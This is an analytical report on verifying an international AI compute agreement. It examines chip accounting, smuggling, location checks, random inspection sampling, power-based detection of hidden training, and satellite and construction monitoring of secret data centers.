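The AI Futures Project expects a project on hidden chips to need more than a decade, which suggests that small secret efforts pose little danger. The computing power needed for experiments and for using a model supports this view. Making a model think for longer, or running thousands of copies as researchers, takes many chips. *The Closing Window* accepts that using a model on a harmful scale might be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already watch. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks designed for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Five thousand chips running for four months would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Baker, Kulp and colleagues chose that scope partly to leave smaller users alone, so it is weaker evidence that smaller efforts are harmless.

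*The Closing Window* predicts that if algorithms keep improving, limits on computing power will probably become unworkable at some point, for instance if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the computing power needed to train such a model falls, finding hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail. Tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones hold up better, because inspectors already know where those chips are.

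Much of this dispute is about whether a secret effort becomes dangerous only by overtaking its rival or by reaching some absolute level of capability. If it has to overtake the rival, the danger depends on how fast the agreement lets the best declared models improve. In Plan A the declared stock of chips grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033. A hidden project with a fixed number of chips would fall behind by a factor of five each year, even if it copied every published improvement, because the declared projects could use the improvements too. Under a pause that freezes the best models, the same project would gain on them threefold a year. Plan A freezes capability in 2035, and from then on a hidden project could begin to catch up.

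If an AI's danger depends on its absolute capability, as the MIRI team believes, a secret project could be dangerous without overtaking anyone, and better algorithms can only reduce the computing power it needs. Restricting research would slow that reduction, but developers would keep the methods they already know.

Forethought sees a trade-off between adding chips and improving software to raise AI capability under an agreement. More chips make a sudden breakout at declared sites faster, while better software helps small hidden projects, because ideas leak more easily than hardware. Forethought suggests favoring algorithms that work well only at very large scale. If developers could find them, the smallest dangerous effort would stay large for longer, but nobody has shown that such algorithms can match the best alternatives.

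The evidence favors the first side for a project that starts afresh with today's methods, which would probably need tens of thousands of chips for a year or more, including those used for experiments. The evidence is much less reassuring for a project that starts from a paused frontier, as one run by a government that signs a pause will, because a few thousand chips might then be enough within a year or two.

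### Evidence that would narrow the range

An independent laboratory could test how small and how fast a secret effort could be without waiting for a treaty. It could give a team 10,000 H100-equivalents and public knowledge, and ask it to match a frontier model released two years earlier. The total chip time, including failed experiments, would measure the combined effect of algorithmic progress and the computing used for research. A second team could start from open weights and the outputs of a stronger model, which would show how much chip time a head start saves. Splitting the same chips between several sites with ordinary internet links would show how much efficiency is lost through dispersal.

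Better accounts from developers would also help. In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing estimates of how much computing power five leading American developers use for research, training and inference (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Comparable figures for more companies behind the frontier would show whether followers get by with fewer experiments. Denain and Wu's sample of three companies cannot show this.

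These tests would measure the chips and time needed to reach a known capability, but not which capability is dangerous. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities than FLOP, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Governments would have to choose a reference model and accept that the choice might be wrong. If the first team needed all its chips for two years to match that model, monitors could concentrate on large sites. If the second team matched it with 1,000 chips in a few months, the agreement would depend on finding projects too small for Aguirre's licensing rules to cover.

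## What chip accounting can reveal

Every secret training effort needs AI chips, whether 1,000 or 100,000, and only a few companies can make them. A government could therefore look for cheating without first finding the secret site. It could estimate a rival's hidden capacity by counting the chips that leave the factories and subtracting the ones at declared sites, then ask where the rest went. But counting can't reveal what the declared chips are computing.

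### From the factory to a registered site

An AI chip such as the H100 combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory right beside it. One factory prints the processors on silicon wafers, a packaging plant joins each processor to its memory, and a server maker builds the finished chips into machines. Very few firms can do the early steps, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, so production is easy to watch.

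| Step | Main suppliers | What a registry could record |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands) | Where each machine is and which production line uses it |
| Processors | TSMC (Taiwan) | Wafers started and working processors per wafer |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Stacks delivered to each packaging plant |
| Packaging | Mostly TSMC | Finished chips, with serial numbers |
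| Servers and shipping | Many assemblers and distributors | Every change of owner |
| Data centers | Many | Arrival, position, removal and scrapping |

Records from one production step help to check the next. If a chip design uses six memory stacks, a packaging plant that secretly made 10,000 chips would leave 60,000 delivered stacks unaccounted for. A cheat would have to falsify records at several companies, probably in several countries. Koopmanschap and Barten would halt production at any factory that inspectors cannot monitor. They think a covert factory for frontier chips is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex.

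Chips become harder to track after packaging. Nvidia often sells to server makers and distributors, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the company books the revenue when they take delivery, which may be well before the chips reach their final owner. Smugglers work at this stage. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald says they usually use a shell company in a country such as Malaysia, which imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A shipment may contain a handful of chips or 10,000.

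Aarne and Petrie propose accounting for chips all the way to their final site. An international body would register chips, data centers, factories and chipmaking machines, and its inspectors would make random visits to check that each was at its registered location. Broken chips would go to a trusted facility for destruction, so that nobody could report a working chip as scrap.

### Book inventory and physical inventory

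Nuclear plants have kept accounts of this kind for decades. An operator adds what arrives to the opening stock and subtracts what leaves, which gives the *book inventory*. The operator also periodically measures what is there, the *physical inventory*. The difference, known as *material unaccounted for*, is almost never zero, because instruments have errors and some material sticks in the pipes. A plant that handled eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1% would have an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, ten times the IAEA's significant quantity. Inspectors therefore check whether the difference is larger than measurement error would explain, so a thief who takes a little at a time could go undetected.

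The same subtraction works for chips:

```
book inventory       = opening stock + chips made − chips scrapped
chips unaccounted    = book inventory − chips counted at registered sites
```

Chips come in whole units with serial numbers, so they are easier to count than plutonium, and Grunewald notes that modern ones can prove their identity cryptographically. But a count will still not match the records, because some chips are always in transit, in storage or broken. Epoch AI estimates that designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025 but that only about 16 million were running, assuming installation takes three months. Nvidia held another $21 billion of unsold stock.

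The accounts also have to be very accurate. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be 0.5% of the end-2025 total, and one of 10,000 would be 0.05%. Subtraction alone could rule out the smaller cluster only if the accounts were accurate to within 0.05%. Chipmakers' internal records might come close to that accuracy, but public estimates are far from it.

### How many chips have a known owner

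No registry exists yet, so the best public figures come from Epoch AI, which estimates them from company accounts, analysts' reports and chip prices. Koopmanschap and Barten (July 2026) cite Epoch's world total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which Epoch had traced 15.7 million to their owners. The 15.7 million matches the estimated holdings of just seven companies, if one adds Epoch's separate figures for CoreWeave and xAI to the 71% of the total that it finds the five largest own.

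| Owner | H100-equivalents (millions) | How Epoch AI arrived at the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 14.3 | Mostly analysts' estimates of their share of Nvidia's revenue, plus their own chips |
| CoreWeave, a cloud company | 0.85 | Its filings on chips and electrical power |
| xAI | 0.55 | Capacity of its data centers in Memphis |
| Chinese companies | 1.12 | Sales of chips made for the Chinese market, and Huawei's output |
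| Everyone else | 3.36 | The remainder |

Epoch estimates companies' shares of the chips from analysts' figures and capital spending, without following the chips themselves. It allots Microsoft 21% of Nvidia's data-center sales because analysts put its share there, and it raised Meta's share from about 11% to 13% because Meta's capital spending had grown. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch has identified the sites of only 15% of the total, about three million, but it looked only for large sites visible in public sources.

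They argue that much of the remaining 4.5 million chips could probably be traced too, which would leave "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest cluster a state could hide.

Some evidence supports the figure of 3.36 million for the remainder. It includes dozens of small cloud companies, national projects in countries such as France and Canada, and Tesla, which had disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents. These owners operate openly, so most of the remainder probably has an ordinary explanation. Epoch's separate estimate of the chips smuggled to China, whose median is 660,000, is also consistent with that figure. Epoch assumes that those chips came through server assemblers and smaller cloud companies rather than the largest customers, so they should be in the remainder.

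But a million is a guess at how many chips further tracing would leave unaccounted for, not a bound. An error of 5% in the world total would by itself add or remove a million, and most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have a range of about a factor of two. The total also counts chips from only five designers and does not subtract retired chips. More importantly, a known company can still hide chips. If the US government secretly took over 2% of the chips that Epoch assigns to the seven American companies, it would have about 310,000, and the ownership figures would not change. Chips could also be hidden among the 1.12 million assigned to China, which Epoch does not divide between companies. If the highest estimate of smuggling is right, Chinese companies held about 2.7 million H100-equivalents that outsiders could not assign to a particular owner.

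The count is also out of date because it stops in December 2025, when the five designers were shipping about 4.5 million H100-equivalents a quarter. Three more quarters at that pace would bring the total to about 34 million by the end of September 2026. If the share without a known owner stayed the same, the amount without one would have grown from 1 million to 1.7 million.

Even a correct upper bound of a million untraced chips would not reassure a rival much. That many chips would have nearly as much computing power as Colossus 2, and about as much as Epoch AI estimates Meta's frontier AI lab used for all its work at the end of 2025. But different smugglers and buyers probably hold the untraced chips in small lots, and no government could simply pool them.

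### Smuggled chips and Chinese production

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025. The median estimate would be about a third of China's computing power, and more than the roughly 400,000 that Chinese companies had officially bought from Nvidia since 2022. Part of the evidence is a crude form of accounting. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China.

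Two other cases also began with a mismatch or a paper trail. In 2026 American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of shipping at least $500 million of Nvidia servers to China. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, allegedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had ordered. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States and says it obeys export law, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Nvidia said in October that the diversion authorities and journalists had found was insignificant next to the capacity China already had. Nvidia can be right about the proven cases even if Epoch is right about the total.

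These discoveries came late. Epoch published its estimate in April 2026, four months to more than two years after the shipments. The estimate was also a range for a whole country, so a government could not use it to work out where to look.

Chinese factories pose a different problem, because their chips need not pass through TSMC. Voronoi's *Ranked* puts Huawei's shipments at 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about 3% of the five designers' total. That is far below Nvidia's 2.96 million, but it is large compared with a hidden cluster. If foreign estimates of Huawei's output were 10% too low, the uncounted chips would fill a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents in about ten weeks. An accurate count would require inspectors in Chinese factories.

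Beijing would have its own reasons to doubt the accounting, since American companies own most of the world's other AI chips. Aarne and Petrie concede that governments may be able to make companies under their jurisdiction falsify records, and they suggest that each major bloc keep its own representative at every facility in the production chain.

### Location checks and the American rules

A government can also make chips report where they are. In the most common proposal, a trusted server at a known place sends a message and the chip answers with its cryptographic identity. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the response time limits how far away the chip can be. Kuala Lumpur is about 2,500 kilometers from Shenzhen, a round trip of at least 25 milliseconds, so a chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur in 15 milliseconds cannot be in Shenzhen. A slow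 answer doesn't prove that a chip is far away, since busy networks also cause delays, and a chip that stays off the network doesn't answer. The method therefore finds smuggled chips only if someone investigates every chip that fails to answer.

The United States does not yet require makers of advanced chips to know where their exports are. The Chip Security Act would require this, through inspections, company declarations or location signals. A Washington research center found in September that signals were the cheapest option, according to Infobae. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Congressman Bill Foster that they could meet them but put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible,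 Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Senate has included the act in its version of the annual defense bill, but it was still pending on December 3. That day, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted an advocate of AI regulation who put the odds that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65%. The act provides for locating chips but not for disabling them, and a House committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

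Nvidia has gone slightly beyond what the law currently requires. On November 30 it announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, a small fraction of what Nvidia ships in a quarter.

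The Commerce Department's rule of November 16 creates records that would be useful for chip accounting. Suppliers need a license if they know that a data center anywhere will give companies based in China, or in about 20 other restricted countries, more than a set amount of computing power, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Suppliers must also keep records of how the data center checks its customers. Factories and packaging plants need a license to hand over advanced chips designed by firms that Washington has not approved, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a license. American companies are exempt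 there but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Vanguard USA article also reports that Malaysia will make data centers disclose their chip imports and power use.

Together these measures could give Washington much of a registry for chips that leave the United States. As they stand, they would do little for a mutual agreement, because they don't cover chips inside the United States or chips made by Huawei, and Beijing cannot see the records.

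### Checking a sample

Nobody can inspect every chip, so a registry would depend on random checks. If inspectors check each chip with probability p, each of n illicit chips escapes with probability 1 − p, and all of them escape with probability (1 − p)^n. So:

```
chance of checking at least one illicit chip   = 1 − (1 − p)^n
with p = 1/1,000 and n = 1,000                 = 1 − 0.999^1,000 = 63%
```

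Aarne and Petrie use this example for new chips that someone has secretly tampered with at the factory. (Their footnote describes the formula as the chance that inspectors sample none, but their own conclusion shows that they mean at least one.) The same arithmetic applies to chips that have gone missing from a registered site:

| Illicit or missing chips | 1 in 10,000 checked | 1 in 1,000 checked | 1 in 100 checked |
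|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The chance of detection depends almost entirely on np, the number of illicit chips that inspectors expect to draw. A state that moved 10,000 registered chips to a secret site would almost certainly fail a check of one chip in 1,000.

These numbers assume that inspectors pick each chip separately. If they instead pick one building in 1,000 and check every chip inside, each chip still has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being checked. But if the 1,000 illicit chips are all in one building, the chance of catching any of them falls from 63% to 0.1%. To keep the 63% chance, inspectors would need to visit a much larger share of buildings.

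The checks also have to be unpredictable. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the House text calls only for "periodic" audits. With enough warning, an operator could borrow chips from another site to replace missing ones, or move suspicious ones out. Checking serial numbers at many sites on the same day would make borrowing harder.

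A check can also fail to identify a bad chip. If it misses half of them, the 63% chance of detection drops to 39%. Innocent mistakes are probably a bigger difficulty. Suppose one entry in 1,000 is wrong because of a lost form or an unreported repair. In a register of 20 million chips, a sample of one in 1,000 would then turn up about 20 innocent discrepancies, give or take four or five, and 1,000 stolen chips would add about one more. Unless inspectors investigated every discrepancy, they would notice a theft only if it involved nearly 10,000 chips, enough to push the total clearly above normal. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with measurement errors.

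And a chip that never entered the register has no chance of being drawn, however large the sample.

### Old chips, new chips and detection delay

How early chip accounting could expose a secret effort depends mainly on whether the chips were made before the agreement. Chips made afterwards could enter a registry at the packaging plant, and every site would have to confirm their arrival, so a missing shipment would be noticeable once it was overdue. Epoch estimates that the time between Nvidia selling a chip and CoreWeave using it fell from about three months in early 2025 to about five weeks at the end of the year. If the registry set similar deadlines for confirming arrival, a diversion of 10,000 new chips could be detected one to three months after shipment, perhaps before the cheater had installed them. Investigators would need longer to rule out a clerical error and convince their government.

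Chip accounting could also quickly reveal that registered chips have disappeared. If inspectors checked a random one in 1,000 registered chips every month, they would almost certainly discover at least one of 10,000 missing chips in the first month. If only 100 were missing, they would have a 70% chance of discovering at least one within a year, provided every discrepancy led to an investigation.

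Accounting is much weaker for chips that a state hid before it signed. Inspectors would find a gap between the makers' sales records and the declared stock, but the gap would not change when somebody began to use the chips, so accounting alone puts no upper limit on detection delay. The gap would not prove bad faith, since a government may not know what its own smugglers hold. Intelligence agencies could at least use the gap to estimate how many chips to look for.

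Aarne and Petrie expect a census of existing chips to reach very high coverage fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies own most of them and already keep records for export controls. They admit that nobody could prove that governments have no secret data centers. Plan A's figure of 98.5% would be hard to reach. The remaining 1.5% of the end-2025 total would be about 300,000 H100-equivalents, the bottom of Epoch's range for smuggled chips. If Epoch's median of 660,000 is right, inspectors would have to find more than half of the smuggled chips and every other chip in the world. Waiting for the missed chips to wear out would be slow, because AI hardware generally lasts several years.

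A government that expected an agreement could also secretly stockpile chips before signing. The five designers' shipments in the last quarter of 2025 were as large as the total that Koopmanschap and Barten counted as untraced, so each quarter without a registry adds millions of chips that are hard to account for. Chipmakers could start recording serial numbers and final destinations now, and a later inspectorate could use those records if both governments could confirm that nobody had altered them.

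## What data-center monitoring can reveal

Chip accounting doesn't show what the registered chips are computing or where any missing ones are. Monitoring data centers could help with both, but each needs different tools. Inspectors at a declared site can count racks, attach meters to power cables and demand records. A government looking for a hidden site usually has to start with satellite images.

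### Checking the work at a declared site

Suppose an operator reports that a site spent a month fine-tuning one model and serving customers with another. Baker and colleagues want inspectors to establish that the reported work produced the models and answers the operator claims, that the models comply with the rules, and that the site's chips did no other work.

Inspectors could repeat part of the reported work to check that it took place. Koopmanschap and Barten credit this idea to Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). During training, the operator saves a copy of the model's parameters at regular intervals, along with the code and data for each interval. It gives inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each copy, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the copy. Inspectors then pick a few intervals at random, repeat the calculation from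 the saved parameters on chips they trust, and compare the result with the next saved copy. Repeating one interval in a hundred takes about 1% of the original run's computing power. An operator might still write code or data that pass this test while training something else, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks among the unsolved research problems.

Re-running cannot reveal work that the operator left out of its report. To find that, inspectors would have to compare the reported work with what the chips could have done:

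```
unexplained work = chips × useful speed × time − reported operations
```

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, can perform about 10^26 FLOP in 30 days. If the operator reports only 90% of that, either the chips ran 10% slower than inspectors assumed or 10,000 of them were used for something else. Real training speeds vary by much more than 10%, and Baker and colleagues treat estimating a site's best achievable speed as another open problem.

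The same percentage error in monitoring can hide more computing at a larger site. One percent of Colossus 2 is about 11,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, more than a quarter of the computation used to train Grok 4. Inspectors who accounted for 99% of the work there could still miss as much computing as a mid-sized secret data center would supply.

Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to narrow the margin. The last row of the table adds inspectors and cameras, which Koopmanschap and Barten find in most of the eight proposals they compare.

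| Method | What it could show | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chips | A log of what each chip ran | One side may not trust the chips' suppliers, and older chips may need replacing |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Whether the data traffic fits the reported work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Power meters and other sensors, plus re-running | Whether the reported work adds up to the total | Nobody has yet built suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and trusted clusters at scale |
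| Inspectors and cameras | Whether the chips are present, connected and switched on | They cannot tell what a running chip is computing |

In July 2025, Baker and colleagues judged that states could probably circumvent the methods in the first three rows until research and infrastructure made substantial progress. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concluded the same month that governments could not yet verify rules on data-center computing, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. Their scheme needs special verification hardware in the data centers and a shared facility, inspected by both sides, that can run checks on confidential data without exposing it.

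Harack and colleagues made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can spread training across many small sites at little cost and that a treaty would also cover military and intelligence computers. A narrower agreement might be ready sooner, but exempting military data centers would leave an obvious place for secret training.

Until better tools exist, governments could switch off the chips they cannot check. Koopmanschap and Barten propose powering down such hardware and continuously verifying that it stays off, with closing a whole facility as a last resort. Inspectors can do this with today's technology, and an operator can cut the power to a building from a single point. Switching off most of the chips that serve paying customers would be enormously expensive, so this option suits a short emergency halt better than a pause lasting years.

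### What the 2026 tests found

Several groups have since tested whether a chip's electricity use reveals what it is doing. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured the current flowing into a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. Its software distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for previously unseen types of model. For one kind of disguised fine-tuning, the detection rate fell to between 48% and 88%, but a second test raised it to at least 98%.

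Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that chips already report, such as power and memory use. They collected data from 93 training jobs, 59 of which they had disguised as something else, and from 59 other jobs. Accuracy was 98% overall but fell to 43% for the hardest disguise. The method also depends on the chip's own reports being accurate. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) warns that current chips offer few readings an outsider can trust and that a well-resourced owner could modify them.

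The software behind both results learns from examples of cheating and does worse on methods it was not trained on. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the current of one H200 while it did only permitted work, then used a monitor that raised an alarm whenever later readings looked different. The monitor caught all 188 bursts of hidden training on the test day, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

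The approach depends on complete and uncontaminated recordings of permitted work. If inspectors forgot to record a type of permitted work, the monitor usually raised constant alarms, so they could at least tell that something was wrong. But if training made up about 5% of the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising any alarm on permitted work. Inspectors would therefore need close control of the site during recording. Kimpson also used a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model, and did not test the monitor against an operator who kept adjusting a disguise until it worked.

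One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 11,000 false alarms an hour at a site with 100,000 chips. Inspectors could look for alarms on many chips at the same time, since a large run would use thousands of chips at once, but a test on one chip cannot show how well that works.

A single power meter for a whole building would be easier to install. The chips in a large training run alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote software to follow this rhythm even when it drifts, and tested it on simulated data. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the software detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false alarm rate. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

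They then simulated eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only the most extreme form of one worked, concealing training in up to 73% of the five-minute readings, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If each day at each site counted as one test, the 96 sites Epoch AI now tracks would produce a false alarm about every ten days, which an inspectorate could investigate.

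In small experiments, hiding the training also meant that the operator needed 93–267% more computing power to reach the same result. If that held at full scale, the 145-day example run on 100,000 chips would take between nine and 17 months. Even a meter that the cheater fooled would therefore lengthen the breakout time, unless the cheater could add chips to make up for the loss.

However, the simulation tested a fairly easy case, in which one large job used 90% of the site's computing power and the software had to tell whether that job was training or inference. Small training jobs ran in the background either way and counted as innocent. A secret run on 1% of a huge site would look much like one of those background jobs. The meter is therefore better suited to a site where large-scale training is banned than to one that mixes permitted training with other work. Governments could make it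 more useful by requiring separately metered buildings for permitted training and other work.

Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data center, and other machines with a similar rhythm can also trigger the alarm. Work on cable taps is at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a cluster's traffic for later checking, but offers only a schematic design. The 2026 results make the five-year estimate look reasonable, and perhaps a little pessimistic for power meters. Once such meters worked, they could raise an alarm at a declared site within a day.

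### What a hidden site looks like from above

A large AI data center is hard to mistake for a warehouse on close inspection. Epoch AI looks for three features together: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Not every site shows all three, since substations in China are often indoors. Analysts can also count the cooling fans to estimate how much electricity the computers use. The estimate is usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, but wrong assumptions can produce much larger errors. Epoch once misidentified the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size.

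The features fade as sites shrink. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that each H100-equivalent needs about one kilowatt, including the rest of its server:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Data centers worldwide at or above this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual for so small a building | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
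| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-meter container | 10,000–30,000 |

These counts come from a 2023 estimate that probably missed many private and Chinese sites, and they leave out other buildings that might look similar.

The best evidence for a limit near 10 MW is an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. The sample was small, so the perfect score above 10 MW is weaker evidence than it seems. If the sample had included 20 large sites, a classifier that misses one in eight would still have had about a 7% chance of finding them all. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that their 10,000-chip limit rests on this single analysis. They add that intelligence agencies may do better than public research, and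 that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort.

A test based on cooling would already miss some ordinary commercial data centers. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside but can each hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips. It expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. Until then, 10 MW is better read as the size above which most, but not all, data centers are recognizable.

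It is also easier to recognize a data center in a satellite image than to find the right image. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, focuses on sites of at least 50–100 MW and says analysts probably could not find even these from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic. Commercial images cost between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so one new set covering all of China would cost at least $140 million. Governments with their own satellites would not have to buy images, but they would still need to examine them and investigate every building that might be a data center.

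Electricity records could narrow the search, since a data center draws power steadily day and night. But so do smelters, paper mills, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines, and American officials have identified 137 such mines that together can draw more than 10,000 MW. More importantly, the records belong to the rival's utilities, and a government that is hiding a data center is unlikely to share them. The records also would not cover a site that generates its own power.

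The limit in megawatts also corresponds to more computing capacity each year. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record power at a single site doubles every ten months, and the record computing capacity doubles every seven. Capacity per megawatt at the largest sites therefore grows by about 43% a year. If smaller sites follow the same trend, a 10 MW building that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold about 20,000 in two years with no visible change from above.

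### How many chips outsiders have located

Epoch AI's data-center catalogue is the best public test of how far this kind of search can go. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American sites in November 2025, with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 15% of global AI computing power dates from then and is out of date. By September 2026 the catalogue covered an estimated 44% at 86 sites, and by November 6 it covered 45%. It had reached 96 sites by late November. Epoch AI, a small nonprofit, thus tripled its coverage in a year using mostly public sources, though the latest estimate has an uncertainty range of 30–78%.

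This is encouraging for a census of declared sites, but it is weaker evidence about hidden ones. Epoch usually learns of a site from a company announcement, a news report or another database, then estimates its size from images and building permits. A secret project would try to produce none of these. Epoch also says it may miss many sites below 100 MW, which together could have significant computing power. That 100 MW threshold is ten times the size at which Clymer's classifier began to fail.

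Coverage of China is thinner still. Only three of the 86 sites were Chinese, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, a website that maps Epoch's data, even though Epoch includes smaller sites abroad than in the United States. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, which would be about 78,000 H100-equivalents. Public research can study a project like this when its existence is no secret. The number of similar sites that nobody has noticed is unknown and can't be determined from a list of known sites.

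### What it costs to hide

All these limits apply to data centers that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that tried to hide its computing power might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult. Their range is a judgment, since there is little public research on active concealment. Larger sites generally require a state to spend more on disguise, private power supplies and slower construction, and to trust more people.

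Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether a state could secretly train a frontier model on 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. The cluster would need 150–200 MW and 75–100 sealed pods. China already runs small commercial pods off Hainan, and a partly submerged data center near Shanghai was using 2.3 MW in May 2026. The secret cluster would need at least 65 times that much power.

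Teague and colleagues consider it feasible to power and cool a data center on the seabed, but repairs would be the main difficulty. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected problems interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Technicians on land often fix such faults by cleaning or reconnecting a cable, which they cannot do inside a sealed pod on the seabed. A state could install many spares instead, but that would be expensive and the training would probably finish late.

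Underwater data-center pods would be hard to find once they were running. Their heat would usually disperse before it noticeably warmed the surface. The hum of their transformers might carry 5–20 kilometers underwater, so a rival would probably have to place listening devices inside the other country's territorial waters. Even there, the hum could be confused with similar sounds from ships and wind farms. Construction would be much easier to notice. Only 14–17 countries can make full-sized submarines, whose hulls require the same skills as the pods, and perhaps 20–30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables. Monitors could track the submarine shipyards and cable-laying ships by satellite.

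Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheater would more likely choose an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building, where repairs are easier and deliveries attract less attention. That seems right, so the underwater study is of little help in assessing the most likely threat, because its estimates of visibility do not apply to a converted factory. For underground sites, Scher and Thiergart suggest sensors that detect digging, but Koopmanschap and Barten think such sensors must be near the suspected site. The sensors could help confirm a suspicion but would be of little use for searching a whole country.

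### Why construction gives the earliest warning

A data center changes most visibly while it is being built. The Federation of American Scientists puts the usual time from concept to operation at 18–30 months, and Epoch AI says that the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in less than two years. Images can show the cleared land, foundations, steel frame and roof, and later the substations and cooling equipment. Free satellite images with ten-meter pixels can show the clearing of a large site.

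The Federation of American Scientists used images to follow construction of a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Ground works were visible on October 14, 2024, one day before the developer, Khazna, announced that construction had begun. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but images from that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna first promised to open the site by September 2025, then moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, about 26 months after the ground works appeared. The images would have given a monitor a better idea of the schedule than the company's statements.

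Ajman was an easy case because the developer had announced what it was building. Without that information, cleared land and a large steel frame could just as well belong to a warehouse. The clearest signs, such as chillers and generators, appear late in construction. Earlier pictures are still useful, because the foundations are visible until the roof goes on, and their layout may show how many rows of computers the hall will hold.

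Suppose a state spends 24 months building a secret site for 100,000 H100-equivalents and then trains a model there for 145 days. If monitors recognize the site when the cooling equipment arrives in month 18, they have almost 11 months before the model is finished. If they become suspicious of the foundations in month six, they have almost two years. Large sites often open in stages, so the state could start a smaller run earlier and reduce these margins.

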